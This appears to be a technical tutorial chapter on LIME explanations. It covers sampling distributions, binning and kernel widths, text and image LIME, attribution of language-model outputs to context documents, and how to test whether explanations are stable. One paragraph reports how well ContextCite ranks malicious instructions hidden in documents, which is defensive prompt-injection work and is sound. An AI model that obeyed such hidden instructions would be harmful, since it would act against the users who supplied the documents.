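Gruber writes in *LIME and Sampling* that the original idea was to perturb real data and stay close to its distribution. The R and Python packages instead draw each feature separately, which ignores correlations between features, and a rare category may never appear in the samples. Gruber says he did not run into trouble from unrealistic samples, and he attributes this to models that behave smoothly where data are sparse. The random forests and neural networks that Hooker and Mentch trained on correlated data give less reason to expect that unrealistic samples will be harmless.

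Sampling realistically also has a drawback. Suppose again that $x_2$ and $x_3$ always share a sign, which makes $f$ indistinguishable from $g=0.2\,x_1+5\,|x_2|$ on real cases. The table gives the large-sample coefficients for A at the default width, first with LIME's independent draws and then with samples in which $x_2$ and $x_3$ share a sign.

| Feature | $f$, independent draws | $g$, independent draws | Either model, realistic draws |
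|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1>0.5$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $x_2>0.5$ | 0.40 | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| $x_3>0.5$ | 0.40 | 0 | −0.58 |

With realistic draws, the two models get the same explanation, as they should if the aim is to describe real cases. But $x_3$ now has a coefficient of −0.58 even though $g$ does not use it. If $x_3$ is above 0.5, $x_2$ is positive. Samples with positive $x_2$ outside A's bin have $x_2$ between 0 and 0.5, where the output is low. The surrogate cannot represent the V-shape in $x_2$, so it uses $x_3$ to partly compensate.

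When LIME's draws are correlated, features the model doesn't use are no longer guaranteed a coefficient of zero. Correlated draws are therefore a poor choice for checking whether a lender's model uses a protected characteristic. LIME's sampling distribution again involves a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

### Sampling around the instance

When binning is off, the software can centre its draws on the instance, which is the easiest alternative to try. The table compares the resulting slopes with those from draws centred on the training mean. All slopes are per unit of the feature.

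| Centre of the draws | Kernel width | Slope for $x_2$ | Slope for $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 1.30 | 1.87 | 2.16 |
| Instance A | 1.30 | 4.05 | 2.77 |
| Instance A | 0.5 | 4.90 | 0.78 |
| True slope at A | | 5 | 0 |

Centring the draws brings the estimated slope for $x_2$ much closer to its true value, because far fewer samples fall below $x_3=0$. It makes the slope for $x_3$ less accurate, because the jump is proportional to $x_2$ and more of the samples near it now have a large $x_2$. Narrowing the kernel width to 0.5 corrects most of this and still leaves about 1,080 effective samples, twice as many as with bins at the same kernel width.

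Centring the draws on A has a drawback, because A is near the edge of the data. About 65% of these draws have at least one feature outside the black box's training range of −1 to 1, compared with 23% of draws centred on the training mean. The formula still works for such inputs, but a fitted model would be extrapolating. Centring on the instance also doesn't account for correlations between features.

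### Putting the weights into the sampling

The chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* describes the option of merging LIME's sampling and weighting steps, so that the samples are local to begin with. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) developed this idea in detail in *GLIME*, mainly for images. For images, LIME switches patches on and off, and the default kernel width is only 0.25. In an image with 20 patches, a sample with one patch missing has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a sample with half of them missing has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. A random sample has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of having at most one patch missing. Almost all the weights are therefore negligible, so the penalty on the coefficients dominates the fit and shrinks them towards zero.

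GLIME's first variant draws samples with probability proportional to the weights LIME would have given them, then weights them all equally. Tan and colleagues prove that this converges to the same explanation as LIME as the number of samples grows, but needs far fewer samples. The same approach can be used with bins. For each feature in the running example, one would draw A's bin with probability $1/(1+3w)$ and each of the other three with probability $w/(1+3w)$. With a width of 0.25 and the default penalty, 5,000 such samples give $x_2$ a coefficient of about 4.2, compared with 0.36 from ordinary LIME.

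This is the least controversial improvement to LIME, since it changes only the efficiency of the estimate. For tabular data, it helps little at the default kernel width, where all the weights are sizeable, but it makes narrow kernels usable.

A second variant of GLIME changes the neighbourhood. When LIME switches off a patch, it replaces it with a reference such as black or the average colour, so all its samples lie between the original image and the reference, and the explanation depends on the reference. Tan and colleagues instead add random noise centred on the original, which removes this dependence. In their image experiments, it also improved local fidelity and stability. Slightly noisy images may still be the wrong neighbourhood, since a user may well want to know what would happen if a whole object disappeared.

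### Sampling from the data or from a causal graph

Several methods try to make the samples realistic. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists GMM-LIME, which fits a mixture of normal distributions to the data; ALIME, which uses a neural network trained to reconstruct the data; and DLIME, which takes samples from a cluster of similar training cases. The R package's density option follows the shape of each feature's distribution but still treats the features as independent. Gruber prefers this option to binning because its coefficients vary less between runs.

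*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2022) introduces CALIME, which learns a causal graph from the data. It samples features that have no causes in the graph from fitted distributions and predicts the others from their causes by regression. For example, if income depends on age, a sample with a different age also gets a plausible income for that age.

CALIME's surrogates reproduced the black box better than LIME's on three of the datasets in its comparison. $R^2$, the share of the variance in the black box's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, rose from 0.489 to 0.683 on red wines and from 0.398 to 0.453 on statlog, but only from 0.657 to 0.661 on banknotes. CALIME also beat LIME on all four other measures on these datasets, though other variants of LIME sometimes did better still. CALIME took about ten times as long as LIME, which needs less than a second.

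These results are encouraging but limited. $R^2$ depends on the samples used to compute it, so a method can score higher because its neighbourhood is easier to fit. A causal graph learned from observational data may also be wrong. CALIME is still subject to the trade-off in the earlier table, because a surrogate fitted to correlated samples can give weight to a feature that the model never uses.

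### Sampling around the decision boundary

A user of a classifier often wants to know what separates this case from the other class. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that the surrogate should then learn the nearby part of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They search outwards from the instance until they reach the boundary, then centre the samples on the point they find instead of on the instance.

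Suppose the running example approves a case if $f$ is positive. A is approved, and so is every case within a distance of 0.6 from it. If the black box returns only the class, a surrogate fitted within that distance has only approvals to fit, so it gives every feature a coefficient of zero. The closest point on the boundary is at $x_3=0$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged. In a modest neighbourhood of that point, the class depends only on $x_3$, so a surrogate fitted there gives $x_3$ all the weight. This surrogate is a good guide to what would most easily overturn the approval.

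It is a poor answer to other questions because it gives no weight to $x_2$, even though a change in $x_2$ could also overturn the approval. It can also change abruptly. If A's $x_2$ were 0.55 instead of 0.75, the closest boundary would be the one near $x_2=0$, and the surrogate would give the weight to $x_2$ instead. A model that predicts a quantity has no boundary to sample around unless the user sets a threshold.

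Laugel and colleagues compared their approach with existing methods on four public datasets, using a measure they adapted to test how well the surrogate matches the local boundary. This measure is appropriate if the user cares about that boundary, but it favours a method designed to match it.

Knab and colleagues found that about half of the LIME variants they reviewed had no public code, and that many papers compared their variant only with standard LIME. It is therefore hard to say which variant is best, even among those whose papers report an improvement.

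### Explaining a region

Amoukou and Brunel propose dropping the kernel. They instead group cases in which the features matter to a similar degree and report each feature's importance within the group that contains the instance. For the running example, the ideal groups would be the cases with $x_3 \geq 0$ and those with $x_3 < 0$.

Their basic method can't find these groups, as they acknowledge with a counterexample: the model $x_2$ times the sign of $x_1$, which has the same structure as the running example without its small $x_1$ term. The method squares its importance scores, so a slope of +5 looks the same as a slope of −5. They suggest adding a signed score to tell the groups apart, but this doesn't work if $x_2$ can be positive or negative, because a case with a positive slope and a positive $x_2$ then gets exactly the same scores as a case with a negative slope and a negative $x_2$.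 A tree that splits the data by the shape of the ICE curves, as in the subgroup methods described earlier, does separate the groups.

### An order for the choices

No setting is right for every purpose, but some decisions depend on others, so it makes sense to take them in the following order.

1. Decide what the explanation is for. To find out what the model does with its inputs, draw the features independently and accept some odd samples. To describe patterns among real cases, use draws that respect the correlations and accept that unused features may get some weight. To explain a classification, consider sampling around the boundary.
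2. Draw the instance's ICE curves and use them to set the bins. A's curve for $x_3$ jumps at 0, so that is where the edge should be. With just two bins for $x_3$, split at 0, its coefficient at a width of 0.5 rises from 3.07 to 4.61. As the width shrinks it approaches 7.5, the true size of the jump, if there is no penalty. If the curves are smooth and the user wants slopes, turn binning off.
3. Compute the explanation at several kernel widths, from the default downwards. In a model without interactions, the width makes no difference to the binned coefficients, apart from noise and the penalty. A coefficient that moves a lot, as the one for $x_2$ does, is therefore evidence of an interaction. Stop before the effective number of samples becomes tiny or the penalty starts to pull the coefficients back towards zero.
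4. If the coefficients do move, look for the feature responsible and restrict the samples to the instance's side of it. With $x_3$ kept at or above 0, LIME gives $x_2$ a coefficient of 5.00 at any width, and the explanation can state the condition under which it holds.
5. Set the number of samples last. More samples reduce the variation between runs, but they can't correct a badly chosen neighbourhood.

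Anyone who publishes the explanation should report these settings with it, including the package and its version. If a coefficient's sign depends on the width and no restriction resolves it, they should report that LIME's result for that feature is inconclusive.

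## Using LIME on text, images and language models

LIME doesn't need to bin text or images, because they already consist of parts it can remove. Ribeiro and colleagues represent a text by its distinct words and an image by its superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels. The black box itself may use a different representation, such as word embeddings.

### Deleting words

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the software does with a text of $d$ distinct words. For each perturbed sample, it draws a number $s$ between 1 and $d$ at random and deletes $s$ randomly chosen words, including every repetition of them. The sample's weight depends only on the share of words deleted:

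$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the cosine distance, which measures the angle between the original's list of ones and the sample's list of zeros and ones. The default kernel width $\nu$ is 0.25.

A toy classifier returns the probability that a review, such as "food was not good", is positive. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "good" without "not", 0.1 if it contains both, and 0.5 if "good" is missing.

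| Text | Words deleted | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| food was not good | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| food was good | 1 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| food was not | 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| was good | 2 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| not | 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| (empty) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

There are only 15 ways to delete words from this review, so the large-sample coefficients are easy to calculate exactly. The second column below gives the output for the full review minus the output with only that row's word deleted.

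| Word | Effect in this review | Coefficient, default width | Coefficient, very large width |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.8 | −0.51 | −0.33 |
| good | −0.4 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| food | 0 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| was | 0 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

LIME correctly picks out "not". The coefficient for "good" combines two opposite effects: the word lowers the output by 0.4 next to "not" and raises it by 0.4 otherwise. This coefficient is slightly negative at the default width, but at a very large width it is positive and the same as the coefficients of "food" and "was", which the classifier ignores. Those two words get nonzero coefficients because LIME chooses how many words to delete before choosing which ones, so the deletions aren't independent, and the coefficients compensate for the interaction between "not" and "good", which the surrogate can't represent.

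Mardaoui and Garreau saw a sign change like this with a real review. The coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They don't find the default width satisfactory for text.

### The theory for text

Their theory gives the values that the coefficients approach as the number of samples grows, leaving out the ridge penalty and any feature selection. At a large kernel width, and up to a constant and an error that shrinks as the text gets longer, the coefficient for word $w_j$ is

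$$E[f\mid w_j\text{ kept}]-\frac1d\sum_{k\ne j}E[f\mid w_k\text{ kept}].$$

A word therefore scores highly if the average output is higher when LIME keeps that word than when it keeps another typical word. For a classifier that checks whether certain words are all present, those words get large positive coefficients and the rest get small ones. This is why the spurious 0.06 for "food" is mostly a problem with short texts.

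Many text classifiers use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere, and scale them so that their squares add up to 1. Deleting some words therefore raises the values of those that remain. As a result, when the model is linear, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's weight in the model and its TF-IDF value. The factor is the same for every word, so LIME still ranks the words correctly.

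As with tabular data, the proof requires far more samples than anyone uses, but runs with the usual 5,000 agreed well with the predicted values for both a small decision tree and a linear model.

LIME works best on text when the classifier relies on single words. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one prediction, LIME listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

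Such a classifier counts words, so broken grammar doesn't affect it. A model that uses word order may behave strangely on fragments like "was not", which is the extrapolation problem again. LIME deletes slightly more than half the words on average, and in a long text, samples missing more than a quarter of their words carry about half the total weight. Because LIME only deletes words, it can't show that a prediction depends on a word being absent from the text, or that reordering the words would have changed it.

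### Switching off image patches

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how the procedure differs in a few details for images. The quickshift segmentation algorithm first groups pixels into patches by colour and position. LIME then switches each patch off with probability 1/2, independently of the others. It makes 1,000 samples by default, and users usually look at the five patches with the largest positive coefficients.

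The weights follow the same formula as for text, so an image with half its patches missing has a weight of 0.50. Tan and colleagues calculated near-zero weights for images because they used the ordinary Euclidean distance at the same width of 0.25. It helps to check which distance the width applies to before setting it by hand.

At a large kernel width, the coefficient for patch $j$ is

$$\beta_j=2\big(E[f\mid\text{patch }j\text{ on}]-E[f]\big).$$

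Since each patch is on in half the samples, this equals the average output with the patch on minus the average output with it off. Suppose a model returns 1 if it finds a certain shape and 0 otherwise, and that switching off any part of the shape hides it. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If it spans $p$ patches, each of them affects the output only when the other $p-1$ are on, so each gets a coefficient of $1/2^{p-1}$.

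Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly, but the total also shrinks. If the shape overlaps two patches, each gets a coefficient of 0.5, for a total of 1, while five patches get 0.06 each, for a total of 0.31. The size of the overlap makes no difference, so a segment boundary that cuts off one corner of the shape halves the coefficient of the patch that contains the rest.

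They also compared LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's slopes along a path from the replacement image to the original. For a network with one hidden layer, the two methods picked almost exactly the same top five patches. For InceptionV3, a large image classifier, the overlap score was 0.35, which corresponds to two or three shared patches out of five. Choosing patches at random would give 0.05. So for smooth models, image LIME approximates integrated gradients, which takes about 20 gradient computations instead of 1,000 queries but requires access to the gradients.

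### The replacement colour

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the patches that LIME switched off, but the software now fills each one with its own average colour unless the user chooses another. For a linear model with a weight $\lambda_u$ for each pixel, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the coefficient is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in\text{patch }j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),$$

where $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar\xi_u$ is its replacement. Consider a model that just adds up the brightness of all pixels. With black as the replacement, each patch's coefficient is its total brightness. With the average colour, every coefficient is zero, because the swap doesn't change the total.

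Filling a nearly uniform patch with its average colour barely changes it, so the patch gets a coefficient near zero even if the model relies on it heavily. Smooth snow, for example, still looks like snow. Filling a patch with black may give it a large coefficient even if the model doesn't rely on it, because the black area may itself affect the prediction. An easy check is to explain the image with two different replacements. A patch that ranks highly with both is more likely to matter to the model.

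If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, LIME cannot show this clearly, whatever it uses to replace the patches. If it fills each patch with its average colour, the picture stays sepia and every coefficient stays close to zero. If it fills patches with grey, small coefficients spread over the whole picture.

### Better segments

The result about split shapes suggests using segments that match whole objects. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) do this in *Beyond Pixels*. Their method, DSEG-LIME, replaces quickshift with SAM, a large model trained to outline objects. It can also split the most important segments into parts, such as a car into doors and windows, and run LIME again. They tested it on 100 images they selected themselves, and adjusted four older segmentation algorithms to give a similar number of segments. The table shows the results for standard LIME, with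 counts out of 100 in the first three rows.

| Measure | DSEG | Four older algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the highlighted segments changes the class | 72 | 33–44 |
| The highlighted segments alone preserve the class | 77 | 68–79 |
| They preserve it against a substituted background | 63 | 19–36 |
| Incremental deletion score (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.79–1.57 |
| Compactness score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.12–0.15 |
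| Average rating from 87 people, out of 5 | 4.16 | 1.99–3.25 |

DSEG clearly does better in the first and third rows. This may be partly because it highlights a larger area, as its compactness score suggests, and removing more of a picture is more likely to change the class. Its incremental deletion score of 1.12 is worse than that of two older algorithms, but this score looks out of line, because DSEG scored between 0.44 and 0.50 with three other versions of LIME. On most of the other measures, changing the version of LIME made much less difference than changing the segmentation.

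The ratings call for more caution because they measure how well the explanations matched people's intuition. A neatly outlined dog looks like a good reason for the label "dog" regardless of what the model used. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that intuitive explanations may not reflect how the model works. If the model relied on a patch of fur texture, a segment covering the whole animal would hide that. DSEG also took nearly twice as long as three of the four older algorithms. Knab and colleagues warn that it may do worse where finding the meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge.

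### From classifiers to generated text

LIME needs a numerical output to explain, but a language model returns text. The usual solution is to take a response the model has already given and compute the probability that it would give that exact response with part of the input removed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the documents that a user or a search tool supplies along with a question.

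1. Split the documents into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability 1/2 and delete the rest.
3. Compute the probability $p$ of the original response given the shortened documents, and convert it to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Repeat this $n$ times, then fit a lasso that predicts the log-odds from the zeros and ones. Each source's coefficient is its score.

To explain one statement in the response, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the preceding text of the response. The runs from step 3 can be reused for any number of statements, so only the first explanation takes much computation.

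ContextCite gives every sample the same weight, which makes it a version of LIME with an infinitely wide kernel. A wide kernel made the explanation much worse in the tabular example, where the features interact strongly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues find that sentences usually don't interact strongly, and that removing two sentences changes the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each alone. Individual words depend on each other more, and when the researchers used words as sources, the scores predicted the effects of deletions less well.

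In one of the paper's examples, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences, because most statements depend on only a few sources. The number of runs the lasso needs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. An explanation with 32 runs still takes about 32 times as much computation as the response itself, although the runs can be done in parallel.

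### How accurate the scores are

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how far the log-probability of the response dropped when they removed the highest-scoring sources. They also measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. They ran both tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarisation datasets, with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one source at a time. Attention weights came close to ContextCite for Llama but did poorly for Phi.

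They also hid malicious instructions in documents and checked whether ContextCite ranked them first. They report in their summary that it did so more than 95% of the time, but the detailed results vary. For Phi-3-mini, it ranked 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of computer-optimised ones first. For Llama-3-8B, it did so for nearly 99% of optimised attacks. ContextCite is useful for screening, but missing about one in seven optimised attacks on Phi-3-mini is still a problem.

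The scores are least reliable when several sources contain the same information. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are 4 if at least one of two passages is present and −4 if both are missing. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a leave-one-out method gives both a score of zero. Before lasso shrinkage, ContextCite gives each a score of 4, because the other passage is missing in half the samples. With five such passages, each score falls to 0.5, even though removing all five still lowers the log-odds from 4 to −4.

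### Cheaper ways to score the context

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the amount of computation. *SelfCite* (2025), which applies ContextCite sentence by sentence, reports that it typically takes 32 to 256 runs, with more runs giving better accuracy. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores with methods such as replacing the large model with a smaller one, and finds that smaller models give less faithful scores. *AttriBoT* treats ContextCite as another approximation to leave-one-out. The example of the two passages shows that the two methods can give different answers even with unlimited computing, so comparing them on that basis is somewhat unfair to ContextCite.

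Using attention takes much less computation, since it needs only one pass. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to make attention more reliable by learning how much weight to give each of the model's attention heads. It learns these weights once and reuses them for every later example, whereas LIME and ContextCite start over for each one.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that a number of runs proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ is enough to estimate all leave-one-out scores to within an error of order $\varepsilon$. The number of passages doesn't appear in this formula, so the saving could be very large for long prompts. But the proof assumes the model responds smoothly to partly masked text, and each run involves derivatives of the model, so the method can't be used on a true black box. They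 tested it on a single prompt of 12 passages with a model of about a billion parameters, and concede that removing each passage in turn may be faster at that size.

| Method | What it estimates | Runs of the model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing one source | One per source | Response probabilities |
| ContextCite | Average effect over random removals | 32–256 | Response probabilities |
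| Attention-based scores | Attention paid to each source | One | Attention weights |
| Liaw and colleagues | Effect of removing one source | Set by the desired accuracy | Gradients |

None of these methods works with a service that returns only text. ContextCite is the closest to LIME's original formulation, and the computation it needs seems manageable for a few dozen documents.

### Scores and reasoning

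A high score means that the response becomes less probable without the source, even if the model misread the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as an advantage because users can use the score to find the sentence that the model misread, whereas a search for supporting evidence would find nothing. The score also depends on the exact wording of the response, so a passage that supplies only the spelling of a name can raise the probability of a sentence without being the reason for its claim.

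Low scores are harder to interpret. In one of their examples, a model answered from a Wikipedia article that an Australian politician represented the Liberal Party, and the highest score was 0.04. In another, a source for a sentence in a news summary scored 34.3. The model may have known the politician's party from its training, but the article probably mentions it many times, and repetition also produces low scores. Removing the whole article would help distinguish these explanations, because the answer would stay probable only if the model didn't need the article.

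Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie, so the second sentence's score includes the effect of this misreading.

Later sentences in a response can also depend on earlier ones. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the explanation may list no sources for the second sentence, because the first stays in place and is enough to derive it. This matters more for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. With the reasoning held fixed, the final answer may seem not to depend on the documents, even if every step of the reasoning came from them.

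*Tokengeist* (2026) addresses a similar problem in long conversations between a model and its tools. It traces the answer back to the earlier messages that influenced it, then traces those messages back to their own sources. This recovered more of the structure than a single round of scoring, both with ContextCite and with attention, but each ContextCite call took 64 runs. The resulting chain shows which pieces of text affected the probability of which others. Deleting text doesn't show whether the model inferred, copied or guessed at each link, because that depends on its internal computation.

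## Testing whether a LIME explanation is stable

LIME draws its perturbed samples at random, so two explanations of the same instance can list different features or give them different coefficients. This variation, called sampling noise, comes from LIME, because neither the model nor the instance has changed. Two nearly identical instances can also get very different explanations, even without sampling noise. That difference may come from LIME, or the model may really treat the two instances differently.

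An ICE curve of a deterministic model has no sampling noise, since the same grid always gives the same outputs. Retraining the model can still change the curve, as happened with the plots of Apley's 50 neural networks. It can also change a LIME explanation.

### Repeating the explanation

Measuring the sampling noise takes four steps.

1. Keep the model, the instance and LIME's settings fixed, and run LIME at least ten times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so each one gives a different set of perturbed samples.
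2. Count how often each feature makes the list, and in what position.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each feature's coefficient across the runs. This is easiest if LIME reports every feature, because a run that leaves a feature out also hides its coefficient.
4. Compare the standard deviations with the differences that matter to the user, such as the gap between the second and third features.

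The extra queries aren't wasted. The mean of ten runs is about as precise as a single run with ten times as many samples.

In the running example, the large-sample coefficients for instance A at the default settings are 0.20 for $x_1$ and 0.40 for both $x_2$ and $x_3$. With 5,000 samples, the coefficients vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.12, so $x_1$ gets a larger coefficient than $x_2$ or $x_3$ in about one run in seven.

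| Samples | Standard deviation of the $x_2$ coefficient | Runs that rank $x_1$ above $x_2$ or $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.23 | Nearly 40% |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | About 15% |
| 20,000 | 0.06 | Under 1% |

The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many queries. The theoretical guarantees scale the same way. Garreau and Mardaoui proved for images that a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to bring the error below $\varepsilon$, and Tan and colleagues have a similar result. Like the guarantee for tabular data, these bounds are far too conservative for choosing a sample size.

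### Two stability indices

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) defines two percentages for comparing runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features. It is the number of features two runs share divided by the number each run selects, averaged over all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether a feature's coefficients agree across the runs that select it. Each coefficient is given a 95% confidence interval, and the CSI is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, averaged over the features.

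Suppose we ask LIME for two features and run it three times on instance A, with the following results. The brackets contain the confidence intervals, which are ±0.18.

| Run | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not selected | 0.47 (0.29 to 0.65) | 0.35 (0.17 to 0.53) |
| 2 | Not selected | 0.22 (0.04 to 0.40) | 0.52 (0.34 to 0.70) |
| 3 | 0.36 (0.18 to 0.54) | 0.61 (0.43 to 0.79) | Not selected |

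Runs 1 and 2 share both features, and run 3 shares one feature with each of them. The VSI is therefore $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12)/3$, or 67%. For $x_2$, two of the three pairs of intervals overlap. Runs 2 and 3 don't, because run 2's interval ends at 0.40 and run 3's starts at 0.43. The only pair for $x_3$ overlaps. The CSI leaves out $x_1$, which has no pairs to compare, so it is $(\tfrac23+1)/2$, or 83%.

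A VSI of 67% is no better than chance here, because choosing two of the three features at random would give the same value on average. In general, the chance level is the number of features selected divided by the number available. Any report of a VSI should include it.

A more serious weakness of the CSI is that it can be high even when the coefficients are very noisy. Noisier coefficients get wider confidence intervals, so if the intervals have the right width, two of them will overlap more than 99% of the time, however few samples LIME used. With only 50 samples in the running example, the $x_2$ coefficient would have a standard deviation of about 1, more than twice its true value, and the CSI could still be close to 100%.

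The index can drop if the intervals are too narrow. This is more likely with a narrow kernel, because Visani and colleagues' formula estimates precision from the total number of samples, even though many of them may have almost no weight. At a kernel width of 0.5 in the running example, the formula gives the $x_2$ coefficient a standard error of 0.08, but the coefficient's standard deviation across runs is 0.12. For most purposes, this standard deviation is more informative.

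Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a gradient-boosting model trained on Italian loan applications. They ran LIME ten times on one good payer, each time limiting the explanation to 7 of the 20 features. Both indices were high when the settings were well chosen. A poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty produced inconsistent explanations, and the indices showed this. Each test took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. Visani and colleagues warn that even runs that agree may describe the model badly.

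### Three sources of uncertainty

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) identifies three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random samples, the choice of settings, and how credible the explanations make the model look, which varies between data points.

The main experiment used artificial data with eight features. A decision tree split the data into six regions, and in each region the outcome depended on a different set of three features. The researchers trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, recording the top three features each time.

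The selected features varied between runs, but LIME tended to select the three that the tree used to define the regions. In three of the regions, these masked the features that mattered locally. When Zhang and colleagues drew the samples ten times closer to one of the points, LIME found the correct local features. Drawing more samples at the original distance would have made the selections more consistent but still wrong.

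Unlike the first two, the third source may not be a fault in LIME. For a text classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography, LIME consistently picked sensible words, such as "crypto", for one document and uninformative words for another. The classifier may have relied on those uninformative words, in which case the explanation was accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and used LIME to explain two high-risk records 50 times each. LIME consistently picked the same five features, including race and age. They call these explanations trustworthy, partly because the runs agreed. Their results on artificial data suggest more caution, because when LIME's samples are spread too widely, it tends to pick features that matter across the whole dataset.

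### Comparing a change with the noise

Sampling noise also matters when comparing two explanations, for example before and after a change in how the data are prepared. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the noise for such a comparison, using LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates its values from random samples. The black box was a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000.

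Patel repeatedly explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people with different seeds to measure a "noise floor", the amount the explanations vary when only the seed changes. He then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin before passing it to the model. He tested six versions, using 3, 5 or 10 bins with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. LIME used 5,000 samples, with its own binning switched off.

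KernelSHAP's score for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor across the six versions. LIME's score changed by more than its noise floor in only two versions, both with three bins, and in only one when the scores are expressed as shares of the total. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats. Without comparing the changes to the noise floor, a researcher would have reported that binning changed LIME's explanations in every version, even though most of the changes were no larger than those from running LIME again.

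For the other versions, the result shows only that binning's effect on LIME was small compared with the noise in a single run, not that it had no effect. Patel used the same seed before and after binning, so those comparisons contain less random variation than the noise floor, which compares different seeds.

The comparison between the two methods also needs correcting, because KernelSHAP used 12 times as many model outputs per explanation as LIME. It used 1,500 combinations of features with 40 background rows each, or 60,000 outputs. By the square-root rule, giving LIME the same number would reduce its noise by a factor of about 3.5, roughly the size of the gap between the methods. Patel acknowledges that the numbers of outputs were unequal and doesn't conclude that either method is more trustworthy.

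The top three features were usually the same in every comparison, including between repeated runs, so someone who only wanted a shortlist would have noticed little instability. These figures come from a single preprint that studied one feature of one dataset with one type of model, so they may not apply to other cases.

### Explaining two nearly identical cases

To measure jumps between neighbours, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, look for the nearby case whose explanation differs most from the instance's, relative to how far away it is. If $e(x)$ is the list of coefficients for instance $x$, the measure is

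$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

This measure is called a local Lipschitz estimate, after the mathematical term for a limit on how fast a function can change. A value of 5 means moving the instance by 0.01 changes the explanation by at most 0.05. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no threshold for an acceptable value and use the measure only to compare methods.

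Tiny changes make no sense for features that take only a few values, so a second version of the stability measure compares the instance only with real cases nearby. This version is much easier to compute, but it can miss a jump in the explanation if no real case lies on the other side of the jump.

"On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) reports that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but that their explanations of a small neural network varied a lot between neighbouring points. For a random forest trained on the Boston housing data, two almost identical cases had considerably different explanations. Adding a little noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the classifier's confidence but dramatically changed some explanations, including LIME's. Overall, methods that perturb the input were less stable than those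 that use the model's gradients.

Some of the instability they measured may have been sampling noise, because they don't describe controlling the random seed. If two instances are 0.01 apart and have exactly the same large-sample explanation, separate runs of 5,000 samples in the running example would typically give coefficient lists about 0.26 apart, which is a ratio of 26. Searching for the largest ratio adds to the problem because it favours pairs whose coefficients happen to differ more through sampling noise.

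Using the same seed for both instances removes most of this problem for tabular data. When binning is on, LIME draws the same samples for both, except that each set includes the instance being explained. Any remaining difference between the explanations comes almost entirely from the change of instance.

### When the explanation should change

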